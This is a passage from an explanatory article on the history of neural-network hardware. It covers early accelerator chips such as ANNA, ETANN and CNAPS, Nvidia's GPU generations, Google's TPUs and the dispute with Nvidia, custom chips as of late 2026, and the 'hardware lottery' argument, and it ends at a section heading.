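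LeCun writes that FPGAs, a kind of programmable chip, matched ANNA only two years later by using an unusual number format. The gap appears to have been longer, since the papers he cites on ANNA appeared in 1991 and 1992 and the one on the FPGA processor in 1996. Ordinary CPUs could not have made up a 500-fold gap even in five years. At 52 per cent a year, they would have needed about 15. One of the FPGA processor's designers was Patrice Simard, who later wrote the 2005 GPU paper with Steinkraus and Buck.

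Bell Labs came close to using Net32k and ANNA to read postal envelopes and bank cheques, but eventually chose software running on digital signal processors, programmable chips mass-produced for sound and communications. By the late 1990s, the group's convolutional networks were reading 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. LeCun concludes that the performance of the whole system matters much more than a chip's raw speed.

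Intel's ETANN, a chip with 64 analogue neurons, was specialised and difficult to use. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* reprints a magazine column in which someone at Intel admits, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Hammerstrom, in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*, explains that the chip stored its weights as voltages in flash-type memory cells. Its multipliers were sensitive to temperature and supply voltage, so the same weights could give different answers when either changed. Training usually took place on another computer.

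Intel replaced ETANN with the digital Ni1000, which was easier to use but ran a narrower family of algorithms. Each of its 1,024 main units stored an example pattern, and the chip found the pattern closest to the input. This made it very fast at one classification method but of little use for the multi-layer networks that later prevailed.

CNAPS is a better test of the argument, because it was digital, programmable and able to train networks. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991), in *CNAPS (Connected Network of Adaptive ProcessorS)*, describe 64 small processors that all ran the same instruction at once, much like GPU cores. Each had 4 kilobytes of memory for weights. At 25 megahertz, the 64 processors could handle 1.6 billion connections a second with 8-bit weights, drawing about 4 watts.

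One CNAPS chip trained NetTalk, a small network that learned to pronounce English text, in 6 seconds. Adaptive Solutions also reported that four chips updated 1.07 billion weights a second during training, compared with 7 million on a Cray-2 supercomputer. The company chose the comparison and did not explain how the Cray was programmed, so the ratio of about 150 is hardly a fair measure.

Desktop processors caught up within a few years. In January 1997 Intel began selling Pentiums with MMX, a set of instructions that each work on several small numbers at once. A 200-megahertz model could multiply four pairs of 16-bit numbers per cycle, for a peak of 0.8 billion connections a second. CNAPS had the same peak with 16-bit numbers, but the Pentium also ran all the buyer's other software.

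Hammerstrom blames MMX and the rapid improvement of desktop chips for the end of most commercial neural-network chips. He was explaining his own company's failure as well as its competitors', but he also puts much of the blame on Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up only part of a program. If a chip makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by

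$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

In Hammerstrom's example, a chip that runs 20 per cent of a speech-recognition program 1,000 times as fast makes the whole program only 1.25 times as fast. A more flexible chip that runs 80 per cent of the program 20 times as fast makes the whole program 4.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law was a weaker objection to accelerators by the 2010s, because training a large network consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication.

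*Neural Networks in FPGAs* (Omondi and Rajapakse, 2002) uses the same reasoning to warn people who wanted to try again with FPGAs. Ordinary processors had passed 1 gigahertz and could carry out several instructions per cycle, so carefully tuned software was already fast. The paper also complains that researchers often compared their hardware with a poorly specified PC. *FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Omondi and Rajapakse, 2006) adds that hardware neurocomputers had never been widely used.

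Machine-learning researchers also lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s, so the market for these chips shrank just as desktop processors caught up. Even a faster successor to CNAPS would have had few customers.

### From Kepler to Volta

Nvidia's GPUs improved quickly in the 2010s, partly because the company adopted features that had made accelerators attractive. Most of the figures in the next table come from a 2022 talk by William Dally of Nvidia. Speeds are peak rates, in trillions of operations per second.

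| GPU | Generation | Year | Process node | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | Kepler | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.95 | No faster | 250 GB/s |
| M40 | Maxwell | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | No faster | 288 GB/s |
| P100 | Pascal | 2016 | 16 nm | 10.6 | 21.3 | 732 GB/s |
| V100 | Volta | 2017 | 12 nm | 15 | 125 | 900 GB/s |

The 32-bit speed of GPUs rose 3.8-fold in five years, or about 31 per cent a year. Their best available speed rose almost 32-fold because of tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits.

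A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs a much smaller multiplier. But the corrections made during training can be too small to register in 16 bits. Near 2, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.002 apart, so adding 0.0005 to a weight of 2 leaves it unchanged. Steinkraus and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2005 with an ATI graphics card that used 24-bit numbers. The network they trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on a CPU. By 2017, researchers had learned to multiply in 16 bits but use 32 bits to add up the results and store the main copy of each weight.

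Tensor cores are circuits for this kind of multiplication. In one clock cycle, each of the V100's 640 tensor cores multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 128 operations (64 multiplications and 64 additions). At 1.53 gigahertz, that gives 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion operations per second.

A custom chip saves energy mainly by avoiding instruction overhead. Dally estimates in his slides that fetching and decoding one instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes 30 picojoules on a 45 nm chip. The arithmetic for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so a chip without the overhead could use 21 times less energy. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so removing the overhead would cut energy use by a factor of only about 1.3. These figures exclude the energy used to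 reach external memory, so an accelerator that stores its weights on the chip could still save much more.

Dally concludes, "What works in an accelerator will ultimately become part of the GPU." The V100 is good evidence for this in arithmetic, but less so in memory. Reaching full speed took about 16 operations per byte of memory traffic on the K20X and 139 on the V100. For a fully connected layer such as the 4,096-neuron example, the batch size needed to reach full speed rose from 32 to about 139, even though each weight took up half as much memory, so work with small batches gained far less than the V100's peak speed suggests.

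Nervana Systems, a company founded in California in 2014, tried to build a training chip while these changes were under way. In 2016 it said its chip would perform ten times as well as the Nvidia Maxwell GPUs it was using for its cloud service. That August, Intel bought the company, which had 48 employees, for an estimated $408 million.

Ten times the M40's peak would have been about 68 trillion operations per second. The V100 passed that figure in 2017, while Nervana's design was still in development. In 2019 Intel presented a version of the design with a peak of about 119 trillion, slightly below that of the two-year-old V100. Intel stopped development in January 2020 in favour of chips from Habana Labs, another company it had just acquired.

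Nervana is the clearest example from the decade of a custom chip overtaken before it reached many customers. Nervana had promised a lead over a GPU already on sale, and Nvidia had a better GPU within about a year. This example does not prove that every such project was bound to fail, since Intel replaced the chip with another neural accelerator rather than a GPU. A tenfold advantage in real training might also have meant more than a tenfold higher peak speed.

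### Changes in the networks

Thompson and Spanuth note that a chip becomes obsolete sooner if the calculations it was designed for change often. Their formula leaves this out, but the version that gives the chip a limited life can include it. With GPUs improving by 36 per cent a year, the custom card that is ten times as fast as a GPU when design starts has to sell 28,000 copies if it stays useful for four years. It has to sell 44,000 if a new kind of network makes it useless after two.

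Image recognition changed first. AlexNet had eight layers and filters of up to 11 by 11 pixels. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft won the ImageNet contest with a residual network of 152 layers, most of them using filters of 3 by 3 or 1 by 1. Communications of the ACM reported that they used GPUs for this work. A block of layers in a residual network computes a change to its input instead of a complete replacement:

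$$y=x+g(x)$$

If the input *x* is 2 and the layers produce 0.3, the output *y* is 2.3. During training, the derivative of *y* is 1 + *g*′(*x*), so the error passes back through the block even when *g*′(*x*) is close to zero. This made very deep networks much easier to train.

Small filters would have left multipliers idle on a chip whose circuits were fixed at a larger size. A unit with 121 multipliers wired for an 11 by 11 filter uses nine of them on a 3 by 3 filter and one on a 1 by 1. A chip that passes results straight from layer to layer would also need memory to hold *x* until the addition. In an early block of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer ResNet, *x* is about 800,000 numbers per image.

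Residual networks suited TrueNorth even less. ResNet-50 has about 3.8 billion connections, which would need the synapses of at least 14 TrueNorth chips, compared with three for AlexNet. But it has fewer than half as many weights as AlexNet, so switching from AlexNet to ResNet-50 would have helped an accelerator such as DaDianNao, which keeps shared weights in ordinary on-chip memory.

By 2016 many of the best speech recognition and translation systems had moved to recurrent networks, which read a sentence or recording one step at a time and feed each layer's output back into it at the next step. The usual kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), has gates that control how much of an earlier result to keep. A gate multiplies one computed number by another, so a gate value of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of a stored value.

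An accelerator designed only for convolution would have done badly on these networks because it relies on reusing each filter weight at many positions, while an LSTM uses each weight once per step. Gates were also hard to implement on TrueNorth and HICANN, whose synapses combine an incoming spike with a stored strength and cannot directly multiply two computed values. GPUs lost some efficiency too, because each step has to wait for the one before, but they could recover much of it by processing inputs in batches. A chip that held all the weights on board would have gained the most.

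Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in June 2017. It processes all the words in a passage together and compares every word with every other, a calculation known as attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Stacking the lists for all the words gives three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and the output is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

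where *d* is the length of a key and softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For 512 words, one such calculation produces 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores.

Attention multiplies two matrices, *Q* and *K*, that both depend on the current text, so neither consists of stored weights. A chip such as ETANN, which held one side of every multiplication as charge in its memory cells, would have had to rewrite those cells for each new sentence. TrueNorth and HICANN would have had the same problem with their synapses. CNAPS could have handled attention in principle, because its processors could multiply any numbers in their memories. But it would have been far too small for a useful Transformer.

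Attention was easy to run on a GPU because it added two more matrix multiplications. The Transformer also removed the need to process a sequence one step at a time during training, which had slowed recurrent networks. The V100's tensor cores suited the Transformer well, although Nvidia had finished designing them before the Transformer was published.

Most of the arithmetic in all these networks remained matrix multiplication or convolution. A neural accelerator with a large matrix multiplier, adjustable layer sizes and enough programmability for new activation functions could have handled every change. Algorithmic progress is a strong argument against chips that fix the connections, the filter size or the kind of multiplication, but a weak one against accelerators in general. But a designer in 2015 could not have known which calculations would last. The risk is smaller for chip designers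 now because large language models still mostly use Transformers.

The networks also changed in ways that suited the hardware that researchers already had. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, gave faster parallel training as a reason for abandoning recurrence and reported speeds measured on Nvidia GPUs. LeCun argues that available tools shape what researchers imagine and pursue "more than we care to admit". An idea that ran slowly on GPUs was harder to test and less likely to spread, so a company designing a rival chip had to predict the choices of researchers who mostly used Nvidia's.

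## Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a custom chip that succeeded

Google avoided most of that guesswork because its first TPU only had to run networks for the company's own services. Google put the chip into its data centres in 2015. By Google's own measurements, the chip ran those networks about 15 times as fast as the Nvidia GPUs in the same data centres.

### A projection about voice search

Google first discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in its data centres in 2006, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Few of its programs could have used such hardware, and those few could run on spare servers at almost no cost.

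Google changed its mind in 2013, after a projection that it would have to double its computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Speech recognition by then relied on neural networks, and adding that much capacity with ordinary CPUs would have been very expensive. Google started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training.

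The engineers began with FPGAs but gave them up because the FPGAs of the time could not compete with GPUs on speed. They then designed, tested, built and installed a custom chip within 15 months of the project's start. To save time, they put the TPU on a card that plugs into an existing server and had the server send it instructions, so the chip did not have to fetch its own. They also left out many energy-saving features and any circuits for skipping multiplications by zero.

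### The systolic array

The main part of the TPU is a 256-by-256 grid of cells. Each cell holds one weight. In each clock cycle, the cell multiplies its weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. Inputs move through the grid from left to right, and totals move from top to bottom. Engineers call this design a systolic array, after the regular pumping of the heart.

The small layer used earlier fits on a grid of three rows and two columns, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. The first neuron's weights are 2, 0 and 1, and the second's are −1, 1 and −1. Each input enters one cycle after the input in the row above, so it reaches each cell at the same time as the total coming down.

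| Cycle | First example (inputs 1, 2, 3) | Second example (inputs 0, 1, 2) | Finished sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuron 1: 1 × 2 = 2 | | |
| 2 | Neuron 1: 2 + 2 × 0 = 2; neuron 2: 1 × (−1) = −1 | Neuron 1: 0 × 2 = 0 | |
| 3 | Neuron 1: 2 + 3 × 1 = 5; neuron 2: −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 | Neuron 1: 0 + 1 × 0 = 0; neuron 2: 0 × (−1) = 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Neuron 2: 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2 | Neuron 1: 0 + 2 × 1 = 2; neuron 2: 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | −2 and 2 |
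| 5 | | Neuron 2: 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 | −1 |

The grid reads each input from memory once, even though both neurons use it, and never has to store an unfinished sum. In the full-size grid, one read serves 256 neurons. This saves a lot of energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than a multiplication.

Once the grid is full, all 65,536 cells work in every cycle. Each does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second. Together they reach a peak of 92 trillion operations per second, about 33 times the peak of one K80 GPU.

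The TPU splits larger layers into squares of 256 by 256 weights and adds up the partial sums in a separate memory. One of Google's networks has a matrix of 600 by 600 weights, which takes nine squares and 18 microseconds. A grid of 512 by 512 would need only four squares, but each would take four times as long, for 32 microseconds in total. The larger grid would have been slower because more of it would have been empty.

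### Eight-bit numbers and external weights

The TPU has room for so many multipliers partly because they work on 8-bit whole numbers. Before a network runs on the chip, software converts its weights and inputs to such numbers, a step called quantisation. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.30 and −0.82 and the inputs 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying the weights by 127 and the inputs by 255, then rounding, gives 38, −104, 128 and 64. The chip computes

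$$38 \times 128 - 104 \times 64 = -1792$$

and dividing by 127 × 255 gives −0.0553. The exact answer is −0.0550. According to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 article on the TPU, Google trained its networks so that they were as accurate with 8-bit numbers as with floating-point ones. The grid also accepts 16-bit numbers, but at half speed if either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits and at a quarter if both do.

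Unlike TrueNorth, the TPU keeps its weights in external memory. Its 8 gigabytes of DRAM can hold several networks at once, while 24 megabytes of on-chip memory hold the outputs of each layer until the next one needs them. The weakness is the DRAM's speed of only 34 gigabytes per second, about a fifth of what a K80 GPU gets. Loading a square of 65,536 one-byte weights takes 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 clock cycles. The grid spends one cycle per example on each square, so it needs a batch of about 1,350 examples to avoid waiting for weights.

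Google's services could not wait for batches that large. One heavily used network ran with a batch of 200, which keeps the grid busy at most 15 per cent of the time and limits it to 13.6 trillion operations per second. The measured speed was 12.3 trillion, a small fraction of the TPU's peak but more than four times the peak of a K80 GPU.

### Six networks on three chips

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with one K80 GPU and Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU on six networks that accounted for 95 per cent of the TPUs' work in July 2016. These included RankBrain, which helps rank search results; part of Google's translation system; and a network from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is an ordinary network in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

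| Network | Share of TPU work | K80 speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (K80 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 (recurrent) | 29% with LSTM1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 (recurrent) | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 (convolutional) | 5% with CNN1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| CNN1 (convolutional) | | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

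On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the K80 GPU. Its lead over the K80 ranged from none on LSTM1 to sixtyfold on MLP1. The MLP1 lead was that large largely because the K80 ran that network at a third of the CPU's speed.

Response-time limits explain part of the gap. For MLP0, the application mentioned earlier, a 7-millisecond limit held the K80 to a batch of 16. The TPU met the limit with a batch of 200 and gave 225,000 answers per second, 16.7 times the K80's rate. With somewhat looser limits, the TPU reached 280,000 answers per second, but its lead over the K80 fell to 7.7 times. The TPU loses little speed to the time limit because it runs one program at a time, has no caches, and doesn't guess what comes next, so a calculation takes nearly the same time on every run.

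Google did not publish the price of its chips, so outsiders cannot check whether the TPU met its goal of ten times better cost-performance. Jouppi and colleagues use speed per watt as a substitute, because power use and the total cost of ownership tend to rise together. A server with four TPUs has a rated power of 861 watts and one with eight K80 GPUs 1,838 watts, so the TPU's advantage is

$$\frac{4 \times 29.2 / 861}{8 \times 1.9 / 1838} \approx 16$$

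Leaving out the 504 watts of the host server in both cases raises the advantage to 29 times. Google's widely repeated claim of "30 to 80 times" better efficiency also leaves out the host, and comes from figures of 29 against the GPU and 83 against the CPU. Using rated power slightly favours the GPU. With the power the servers drew when busy, 384 watts for the TPU server and 991 for the GPU server, the advantage including the host would be about 20 times. But data-centre servers are rarely fully busy, and at a tenth of full load the TPU still used 88 per cent of its full power, compared with 66 per cent for the K80.

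### Whether the comparison was fair

The K80 was a reasonable choice for a company buying hardware in early 2015. Nvidia had announced it about six months before Google installed the TPU, and both chips used a 28 nm process. But Ian Buck of Nvidia told The Next Platform that his company had designed the K80's generation in 2009 for scientific computing, before anyone had tried deep learning on it.

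Google ran the K80 without its boost mode, which raises the clock speed from 560 to as much as 875 megahertz, because it would have had to provide power and cooling for the higher speed all the time and so put fewer cards in each server. On LSTM1, boost mode made the K80 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power. Boost mode would therefore have narrowed the TPU's lead in speed but hardly affected energy efficiency.

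Leaving out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs affected the comparison more. Google ruled them out because their internal memory does not check for errors, which is a problem for a company with so many servers. The M40, a Maxwell card released in November 2015, had about 2.4 times the K80's peak speed. If it had used the same share of its peak as the K80 did, the TPU's lead would have been about sixfold. A buyer who could tolerate occasional memory errors would have had much less reason to want a TPU.

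The comparison with the CPU favored the TPU more. Google ran the CPU's networks in floating point because rewriting them for 8-bit numbers took a lot of work. The one network it did rewrite ran about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU in speed per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

The weighting may also favour the TPU because it reflects the work Google already ran on TPUs. Engineers had less reason to move a network to the chip if it ran badly there.

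### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded in April 2017, within days of Google's results, by comparing the TPU with the P40, a 16 nm GPU from 2016 that could handle 8-bit numbers. Nvidia listed the P40's peak as 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 346 gigabytes per second, ten times the TPU's. Nvidia's chart showed the P40 running twice as many inferences per second as the TPU, with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds.

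Nvidia had no TPU to test, and the chart seems to have combined two different measurements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*, Nvidia said the P40 was up to 26 times as fast as the K80. Google's unweighted average for the TPU was 13 times the K80, and dividing the first figure by the second makes the P40 look twice as fast as the TPU. But Nvidia's figure came from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, while Google's was an average over six networks of three kinds. On Google's two convolutional networks, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80, so the P40 and the TPU were probably about equal on networks of this kind.

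The P40 and the TPU may have been close on MLP0 too. Within the time limit, the K80 reached about 19 per cent of its peak speed on that network. Nobody published such a test of the P40, but at the same share of its 8-bit peak it would give about 226,000 answers per second, almost exactly the TPU's rate.

The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* converted Nvidia's chart into absolute numbers and gave the P40 560,000 inferences per second on GoogLeNet. That is impossible because GoogLeNet needs about 3 billion operations per image, so the P40 would have had to run at more than 30 times its peak. The article had started from the TPU's 280,000 inferences per second on MLP0, a far smaller network.

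The P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75. The TPU therefore did 3.3 times as much work per watt if the two were equally fast, and about 1.7 times as much if the P40 was twice as fast, even though the TPU was made with an older manufacturing process. Nvidia also sold the P4, a 75-watt card with a little less than half the P40's speed. If Nvidia's chart is accurate, the P4 was nearly as fast as the TPU at the same rated power.

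In a 2018 article, Google replied that the P40, like Maxwell, lacked error checking on its internal memory, and that a fair comparison with a newer GPU would use a newer TPU. Giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 would have roughly tripled its speed and used another 10 watts. Google added that between 2014 and 2017, newly announced Nvidia GPUs took 5 to 25 months to become available from cloud companies, so customers could not immediately use the GPU with the best specifications.

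Buck also argued that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU than on a TPU. The Next Platform estimated street prices of $2,100 for the P4 and $4,700 for the P40, but his claim can't be verified without knowing Google's costs. A TPU was less than half the size of the Haswell CPU and used cheap memory, so each additional one was probably inexpensive to make, but Google also had to pay for the design.

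Nvidia's reply shows that a GPU could match the first TPU's speed within about two years, mostly by adopting 8-bit arithmetic and a newer manufacturing process. By then Google had been using its TPUs, which had spared it from buying many slower chips.

### Why the TPU worked for Google

Google had enough inference work to justify the chip before anyone designed it. Without the chip, Google would have had to double its data centres, so the project easily met the first condition of the two-for-two rule. The company also did not need to find customers or price the chip to attract them.

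The work was also fairly predictable, because the arithmetic remained matrix multiplication even as the networks and the demands on them changed. In 2014 some people at Google expected that most services would wait for large batches, but the developers of many interactive services also wanted the chip, and the developers of LSTM1 cut their time limit from 10 to 7 milliseconds. The TPU lost much of its speed when a network's shape did not suit the grid. Some layers of CNN1 were too narrow to fill it, which was one reason the network reached only 14 trillion operations per second, compared with 86 trillion for CNN0. Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness in current tensor processors, which lose efficiency when inputs vary in length and the software has to pad them to a fixed size.

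Google's developers could switch to the TPU easily because Google controlled the software. The six networks were programs of 100 to 1,500 lines, typically written in Google's TensorFlow, and the company's software could translate them for either a GPU or a TPU. In the same year, Microsoft put FPGAs into its data centres in a project called Catapult, but getting the best speed from them required long programs in Verilog, a language for designing circuits.

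Finally, inference required less of the chip than training did. It could use 8-bit numbers, it didn't change the weights, and each TPU could answer requests without communicating with the others.

| Project | Large buyer from the start | Ran ordinary networks | Widely used framework | Inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TrueNorth | No | Only after special training | No | Yes |
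| SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS | No | Not their main purpose | No | No |
| Nervana | No | Yes | Had its own, but few people used it | No |

TrueNorth was built for inference, which is easier than training, but it had none of the TPU's other advantages. IBM had no service that needed thousands of the chips, and each customer would have had to retrain its networks to fit the chip's limits. Nervana avoided the problems of spiking neurons but designed its chip for training, so it had to match the precision and flexibility of GPUs and win over researchers one by one.

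These conditions made success much more likely but did not guarantee it. Facebook had huge demand and its own framework, yet in 2018 it still did much of its inference on CPUs. Drawing general rules from one success is also risky.

### The second TPU

When Google revealed the first TPU in 2016, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was unworried. CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google's AI chip* quotes him as saying that training was "billions of times more complicated" than inference and that GPUs were still much better at it. But Google had been working on a training chip since 2014, and put it into use in 2017 as the second TPU.

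One of these chips would have taken between two and 16 months to train a single Google production network, so the company designed a machine of 256 chips. The chips had to exchange corrections constantly so that they all ended each step with the same weights. Google connected each chip directly to four neighbours in a 16 by 16 grid whose edges wrap around, so that the corrections did not have to pass through the host servers.

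The engineers also fixed the first TPU's slow memory by placing stacks of DRAM right beside the processor, which gave 20 times the bandwidth. They replaced the single large grid with smaller ones of 128 by 128 cells. In simulations of convolutional networks, four small grids kept 37 to 48 per cent of their multipliers busy, while one large grid of about the same area kept 22 to 30 per cent busy.

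Eight-bit whole numbers were too coarse for training, so Google devised a 16-bit floating-point format called bfloat16. The standard 16-bit format uses 5 bits for the size of a number and 10 for its digits, and it rounds a correction of 0.00000001 to zero. Bfloat16 uses 8 bits for the size and 7 for the digits, so it can represent numbers as small as the 32-bit format can, though less precisely. The chip still adds up the products in 32 bits. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Counting one digit that each format leaves implicit, bfloat16 has 8 and the standard 16-bit format has 11, so a bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size (8² / 11²).

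Early in 2015, while Google was still designing the chip, researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values so that they average zero across a batch. It could make training up to 14 times as fast, so the chip had to support it. The engineers enlarged the part of the chip that did additions and multiplications outside the matrix grids, because batch normalisation needed many of them. If the technique had appeared a year later, Google might have had to choose between delaying the chip and releasing an outdated one.

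Each of the new chips had a peak of about 45 trillion operations per second. In May 2017, FedScoop's *The Era of AI Computing* carried a text in which Nvidia compared this with the 120 trillion of its new V100. Actual training speeds were closer. On five programs that both companies entered in the industry benchmark MLPerf in 2019, the V100 was on average 1.9 times as fast as the second TPU and about as fast as the third, which Google had introduced in 2018.

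On Google's own production networks, the V100 was only 0.4 times as fast as the second TPU. This is weak evidence about the hardware, because Google's programmers had not adapted those networks to the V100's fast 16-bit mode. The TPU's stronger advantages were price and scale. Renting a V100 from Google cost 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as renting a TPU, though Google set both prices. On 1,024 third-generation TPUs, four of six production networks ran at 96 to 99 per cent of perfect efficiency, and the other two ran at 14 and 40 per cent.

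Outside users could test the second-generation TPU through Google's cloud service. Kochura, Gordienko and colleagues (2018), in *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units*, trained a small network on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Four TPU chips were up to ten times as fast as a K80 GPU, but they were faster only with batches of more than 512 images. The four chips had at least 20 times the K80's peak speed, so the small network evidently left much of their capacity unused.

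### Custom chips in late 2026

Neural accelerators have since become a large business, though still much smaller than Nvidia's. The table gives the peak speeds that the makers announced for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

| Chip | Maker | Date | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | Announced March 2024 | 4,500 | 8 |
| Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation | Google | On general sale November 2025 | 4,614 | 7.4 |
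| Trainium3 | Amazon | On general sale December 2025 | 2,517 | 4.9 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | Announced September 2025 | 1,000 | 1.6 to 4, depending on the version |

Ironwood roughly equalled the B200, but more than a year and a half later, and Nvidia planned to release a much faster generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Peak speed matters less to large buyers than the cost of a complete system. Google trained Gemini 3, released in November 2025, on TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. That month Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Even so, the size of Nvidia's data-centre revenue shows that most buyers still choose GPUs.

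Chinese companies have reason to accept Huawei's slower chips because the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. Software was a serious obstacle. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, notes that developers had long tuned their inference software for Nvidia's CUDA and left Huawei to adapt it. In October 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program that runs its services. It works on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

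On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The chips already handle a large volume of requests from real users. Each card brings in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to a report in China's *National Business Daily* (叶, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026).

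*Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), another Chinese newspaper, reports in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that requests averaged 98,400 tokens. Half of them got their first token of output within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. The wait was short largely because DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 97.2 per cent of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. These figures show that the Ascend chips are good enough for a major service, but DeepSeek published no matching figures for Nvidia's GPUs to compare them with.

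The newspaper also quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, who says that inference is easier to adapt to particular hardware than training is, because the weights stay fixed. Zhong expects that moving more inference to Chinese chips would free some high-end processors for developing new models.

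## Whether GPUs won on merit

A research method can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another method is just as good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this effect and used neural networks as the main example. Neural networks lost out to other methods for decades while researchers had only CPUs, and overtook them after researchers began training neural networks on GPUs.

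People draw two conclusions about GPUs from this history. The first is that GPUs were fast enough to show how well neural networks could work, while CPUs were too slow. The second is that GPUs crowded out spiking networks and sparse networks (those that leave out most of the possible connections), which might have done as well on other chips. The first could be true even if the second is false.

### Hooker's argument

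Hooker's argument about neural networks runs as follows:

1. Researchers had most of the parts of a deep network by 1989, including backpropagation and convolution.
2. Deep networks did not win wide acceptance until the 2010s.
3. CPUs were bad at matrix arithmetic because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory, so training many layers was impractical.
4. Specialised machines did not fill the gap, because they lacked shared software and a consumer market, and many of them suited logic programs better than neural networks.
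5. GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics, were fast enough to train deeper networks, which then began to win contests.
6. Unsuitable hardware, rather than any weakness in the method, was therefore the main cause of the delay.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, languages that suit logical rules, and Hooker thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular.

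Contrary to the premise about CPUs, GPUs have the same bottleneck, though they have more memory bandwidth and more arithmetic units. Hooker also says that two CPU cores and four GPUs matched Google's 16,000 CPU cores, which overstates the result because Coates and colleagues used 12 GPUs.

### How far GPUs rescued neural networks

A rough calculation shows how much slow hardware mattered. AlexNet has 724 million connections, each needing two operations, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network. Its designers made about 90 passes through roughly 1.3 million images, so training took

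$$724\ \text{million}\times 2\times 3\times 1.3\ \text{million}\times 90\approx 5\times10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

A mid-1990s workstation, at LeCun's figure of 10 million operations per second, would have needed about 1,600 years to train AlexNet. A 2012 desktop CPU, at a tenth to a twentieth of a GPU's speed, would have needed four to seven months. AlexNet's two GPUs took less than a week. General progress in chips had made training thousands of times faster since the 1990s, and switching to two GPUs made it another 20 to 40 times faster. The switch to GPUs mattered a great deal to a small university group, which could not wait months for each result.

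GPUs alone were not enough. *Close to the metal*, a study of how hardware shaped AI, quotes a deep-learning pioneer from Bell Labs who wished general-purpose computing on GPUs had come ten years earlier. But the same pioneer recalls that people at Microsoft tried neural networks on GPUs in the mid-2000s and "no one was interested". Steinkraus and colleagues published their GPU results seven years before AlexNet.

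LeCun gives four reasons for the revival around 2013: better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and free software. The better methods included dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one. William Dally of Nvidia gave hardware more of the credit in MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019). He pointed out that many of the algorithms dated from the 1980s. Nvidia sold the hardware, though, and LeCun's list fits the seven-year delay better. GPUs probably brought the revival forward by several years and let small groups take part.

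### Whether GPUs crowded out other networks

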